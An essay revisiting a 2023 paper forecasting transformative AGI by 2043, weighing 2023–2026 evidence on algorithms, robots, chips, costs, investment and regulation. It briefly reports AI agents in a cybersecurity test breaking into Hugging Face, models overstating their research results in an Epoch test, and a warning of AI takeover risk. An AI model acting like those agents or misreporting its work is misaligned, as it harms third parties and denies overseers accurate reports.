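Metaculus forecasters don't bet money, but that is a poor reason to set their forecasts aside. On 64 AI questions with known outcomes, the community forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. This is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The record is modestly better than guessing, and money would add little to a forecast for 2043 if traders don't want to wait that long for their winnings. Better reasons for caution are that Metaculus's criteria for AGI are much easier to meet than the paper's definition,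 and that accuracy on short-term questions is weak evidence of accuracy twenty years ahead.

Sanders also argued from the behaviour of investors, who have money at stake. He calculated that a 10% chance of capturing 10% of the gains from doubling the world economy for ten years would be worth about $10 trillion. AI companies' valuations, spending and hiring were nowhere near that scale at the time. This is some evidence that investors did not expect transformative AGI soon, but they may simply not have considered the possibility seriously, or may have expected competition to reduce the profits.

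Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer used AI Impacts' 2016 survey to argue that AI researchers underestimate the difficulty of jobs they don't know. The respondents expected machines to be able to do a surgeon's work by about 2053 but an AI researcher's only around 2100. This fits the argument, since people usually see the difficulties of their own work most clearly, but it fits equally well with researchers overestimating how hard their own job is to automate. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, for example, expect AI to take over coding and AI research before most other work.

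The survey's track record doesn't show a general bias towards optimism. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the survey's forecasts for 32 specific milestones about six years later and judged them about right overall, although AI still could not fold laundry or master the video game *Angry Birds*. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reasonably doubt what AI researchers say about unfamiliar jobs, but this record gives them much less reason to think the researchers' dates are decades too early.

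### Individual forecasts in late 2026

Several well-known forecasters gave new dates in late 2026, again for different events. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He changed his forecast mainly because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. The forecast concerns expertise, so it could come true without cheap robots or large-scale use.

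The researcher Ege Erdil expected a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median for full automation, which is much closer to what the paper forecasts, was 2040. Although Erdil doubts the fastest scenarios, that median implies a probability above 50% by 2043.

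In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich predicted "AGI 2027" in the annual *State of AI Report*. Lee points out that Benaich didn't define AGI, so the prediction will be hard to score.

Christiano, who had criticised the paper's method in 2023, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia reported that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. A takeover could happen without the transformative AGI that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were forecasting.

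## What has happened to the paper's assumptions, 2023 to 2026

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders supported their ten probabilities with observations about the technology, markets and politics of 2023. By December 2026, AI's abilities and investment in AI had grown much faster than they had expected. Robots, driverless cars and the job market had changed more slowly, which was closer to what they had expected.

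### Algorithms and AI research

In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that GPT models could barely plan, reflect or search. That is no longer true of the best models. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

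Finding proofs like these requires planning, checking and abandoning approaches that fail, so they are a good reason to raise the paper's 60% estimate for algorithms. Sanders had explained that the other 40% was the chance that in 2043 no algorithm could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation. That outcome seems less likely after 2026, although mathematics is only one field.

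AI has done less well at inventing new AI methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to come up with a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

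These tests matter because the paper's critics expected automated research to bring AGI much sooner. Sanders had argued that even a large gain in researchers' productivity might not do so. If AI research depends equally on labour and on capital such as computers, and has diminishing returns, making labour four times as productive "may not be all that path-breaking". In the simplest such economic model, it would double output. Ryan Greenblatt thinks a gain of that size would matter more. In an essay listed by the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), he says he would radically shorten his timelines if Anthropic's Mythos model had really made the company's employees four times as productive.

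### Learning and jobs

The paper's second factor, a 40% chance that AI can learn jobs faster than people do, has changed less. In the discussion of the paper, Sanders explained that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, could learn so quickly because a computer can simulate the whole game and tell at once who has won. Neither is true of driving, where companies have to send out cars, collect data, retrain the system and send the cars out again.

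Like chess, mathematics lets an AI make millions of attempts without waiting for results from the real world, because a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof. The proofs of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how fast AI could learn to manage a company, one of Sanders's examples. He pointed out that companies rarely hire a chief executive with less than two years' experience, however clever and well read, because some of the skills come only from dealing with customers, suppliers and staff.

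Researchers have started testing AI on work of this sort. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the experiments include a real café and a real shop where AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The episode, recorded in July 2026, describes complex real-world tasks as a remaining gap and treats the difference between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

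Driverless taxis have become a real business since the paper used them as an example of slow progress. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Uber reported 3.5 billion trips worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, including deliveries, or about 270 million a week. Waymo's rides equaled about 0.15% of Uber's volume, too few to have had much effect on driving jobs outside a handful of cities.

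Sanders's forecasts about driverless cars have held up well. In 2018 he gave a 90% chance to each of two predictions: that the public would not be able to buy them by 2025, and that they would appear as taxis years before individuals could buy them. He also expected companies to introduce them city by city, starting in the United States. By 2023 he was regularly riding in Cruise's driverless taxis in San Francisco. He thought it fairly likely that by 2030 such services would be on track for wide use across the country, with human drivers working alongside them for many years. Cruise lost its California permits later in 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi service in 2024.

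Radiology also still supports the paper. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes offered a record number of diagnostic radiology places that year, and that radiologists' pay had risen sharply since 2015. AI can read many scans well, but radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and cheaper scans may lead hospitals to order more of them.

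The wider job market shows some effects, mainly on young people. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen did not find widespread displacement, but they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

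All of this is much closer to what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected than to the automation of nearly all work, but it is weaker evidence about 2043. An AI that can do 90% of a job may barely change employment in it, because somebody still has to do the rest. Employment could then fall quickly once AI can do the last 10%.

### The cost of running AI

The paper projected that chips would improve by about 27% a year, which compounds to roughly 120-fold over twenty years. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling far faster, by about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents within 18 months. Most of a drop that fast has to come from better models and software, since chips don't improve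 nearly that quickly.

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is not the cost of having AI do an hour of human work. The score is a fixed target, and developers can train small, cheap models to reach it without giving them all the abilities of the large model that reached it first. Benchmark questions are also short, while an hour of real work may involve finding out what the problem is, using several tools and fixing mistakes. An employer also has to pay for failed attempts and for someone to check the result. On the hardest problems, developers have used the savings to run more AI for longer. One solution took 10,000 agents 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours. AI can't yet do some jobs at any price, so their cost can't be tracked.

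The fall in prices still matters a great deal for the paper's 16% cost factor. Suppose an AI able to do any job first appeared at $250,000 an hour, the low end of the paper's estimate for matching a human brain on 2023 hardware. Its price would have to fall 10,000-fold to reach $25 an hour. If the amount of AI work a dollar buys grew by 27% a year, that would take about 39 years. It would take a little over eight years if the amount tripled each year, and less than four if it grew 13-fold each year.

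Sanders did expect something like this eventually. He wrote in the discussion that early AGIs would be "horribly inefficient" by later standards and would then improve rapidly. The difference is in the timing. If capable but expensive AGI arrives in 2041, there probably isn't time for its price to fall before 2043, but there is if it arrives in the early 2030s, even if the cost of real work falls much more slowly than the cost of benchmark answers.

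### Robots

Robots have improved but are still far from doing most physical work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept with one kind of task, and one failure in 25 attempts is a lot for a factory. In the same month, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*).

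Price looks like the smaller obstacle. The paper allowed up to $200,000 for a robot that lasts 20,000 working hours. The Chinese company Unitree put its G1 humanoid on sale in 2024 for about $16,000, and 1X began taking orders in 2025 for Neo, a $20,000 household robot. Neither can do most manual jobs, and nobody has shown that either would last 20,000 working hours.

Sanders suggested a test for whether robots are limited by their hardware or their software. He argued that many people around the world would be happy to control a robot remotely for $1 an hour, so if robot hardware were good enough for most jobs, companies would already be hiring those people. In 2023, companies rarely did. 1X has since planned to have its staff remotely operate its Neo robot for chores it can't do alone. This is a small step in that direction, but remote-controlled robots have not taken over any major category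 of manual work.

The biggest gap is in robot production. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. By the paper's estimate, AI might need 40 million new robots a year, about 3,000 times as many, to do a tenth of the world's work. Shipments would reach 40 million in about 2037 if they doubled every year, but not until about 2045 if they grew by half each year. Not every useful robot has to be a humanoid, and factories already install about half a million industrial robots a year, but most of those repeat a narrow set of movements in a fixed place.

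### Chips and power

Spending on chips has grown much faster than the 50% a year that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called "blistering". They started from Nvidia's data-centre revenue of about $16 billion a year. The table compares 50% annual growth with the revenue in Nvidia's annual results.

| Fiscal year ending in January | At 50% growth from $16 billion | Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
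| 2024 | $24 billion | $48 billion |
| 2025 | $36 billion | $115 billion |
| 2026 | $54 billion | $194 billion |

Revenue had grown about twelvefold in three years, more than three times as much as the paper's "blistering" rate would have produced. The number of chips grew less than revenue because Nvidia was also selling more expensive products at higher profit margins. The paper's 46% estimate for chips and power concerns silicon wafers and power plants, which take years to add. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use just under 3% in 2030. Memory chips are already scarce. Android Authority, citing the research firm IDC, reported in December 2026 that AI orders and supply agreements had taken about half of the available capacity.

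The paper also claimed that nobody would spend $1 trillion on a model by 2030. Nobody has, but total spending is approaching that size. The 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta add up to as much as $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026), compared with about $410 billion spent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic alone has disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026).

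These sums pay for many models and for serving hundreds of millions of users, so the claim about a single model may well still be true in 2030. But it now gives less support to the paper's pessimism. Sanders had argued that human-level artificial researchers would change little if they cost as much as people, because AI companies were "limited by willingness to spend". Those companies have since become willing to spend far more, even without AGI.

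### Regulation, war and other interruptions

None of the five interruptions has derailed AI so far. The main laws on advanced AI regulate its development without stopping it. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do the same from January 2027, as The Paypers explained in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Three proposals in the US Congress would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

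The paper predicted that anxiety about jobs would push governments to slow AI development, but much of the pressure in 2026 came from AI companies and their employees, and from incidents in which AI agents got out of control. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and California later sued OpenAI over it. 80,000 Hours lists a statement, *Pacing the frontier*, in which more than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development.

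Incidents like the Hugging Face attack could lead to the AI-caused delay that the paper considered, even if no AI intended it. So far, the proposed delays are short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Even several delays of that length would not push AGI past 2043 unless it would otherwise have arrived very shortly before then. A lasting international limit could delay it that long, and the idea has more support among AI companies than in 2023.

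China has not invaded Taiwan, the main war risk in the paper. The supply of advanced chips still depends heavily on the island, though a little less than before. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of these chips, began producing wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, but the large technology companies kept increasing their spending on AI.

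There has been no new pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 and no depression, but the AI boom has itself become an economic risk. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to dangers in the financial system, according to Reuters. A crash in AI investment could slow data centre construction even without a wider depression.

The uneventful years since 2023 justify only a small increase in the interruption factors. If the risks were spread evenly up to 2043, the chance of avoiding all five would have risen from about 38% to about 45%. The increase should probably be smaller, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected some of these risks, especially regulation and war, to become more likely as AGI approached.

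### The investor test

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took Anthropic's valuation of $4.1 billion as a sign that investors did not expect transformative AGI soon. In February 2026, investors valued the company at $380 billion, more than 90 times as much. Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion in October 2025. In the 2023 discussion, Sanders had imagined a boom in 2035 in which everyone could see AGI coming and Nvidia was worth $10 trillion.

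Investors expect far more from AI than they did in 2023, but these prices don't require transformative AGI. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and a company growing that fast can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars by selling software. Sanders had valued a small chance of sharing in the gains from AGI at $10 trillion, about 25 times Anthropic's valuation in February.

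Interest rates suggest a different conclusion. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that if people expected to be vastly richer within a couple of decades, they would want to save less and borrow more, which would push up real interest rates (rates after inflation). In a standard economic model, expecting incomes to grow ten percentage points faster each year raises the real rate by about ten points or more.

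The paper gave real interest rates of 1.2% for one year and 1.6% for thirty years. At the start of 2026, the thirty-year real yield on US government bonds was about 2.6%. A rise of one percentage point is much too small to suggest that bond investors expect explosive growth, and heavy government borrowing could explain it just as well. This test therefore still favours the paper, although it measures what investors believe, and many may never have considered transformative AGI.

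### The authors since 2023

Neither author appears to have published a revised estimate for 2043 or a bet on it, though brief searches might have missed one. Allyn-Feuer seems to have written nothing further about the forecast. In the original forum discussion, Sanders apologised for seeming disingenuous and said he would probably stop posting there for a while.

In an undated comment on the risk of human extinction from AI, Sanders used some of the same reasoning as the paper. He argued from precedent that no technology capable of killing more than a million people had ever been cheap and easy to copy, and that no supply chain had been so fully automated that it could sustain itself with enough intelligence. He also allowed that sceptics might start with low probabilities and raise them by a few points after finding flaws in their early thinking on closer study.
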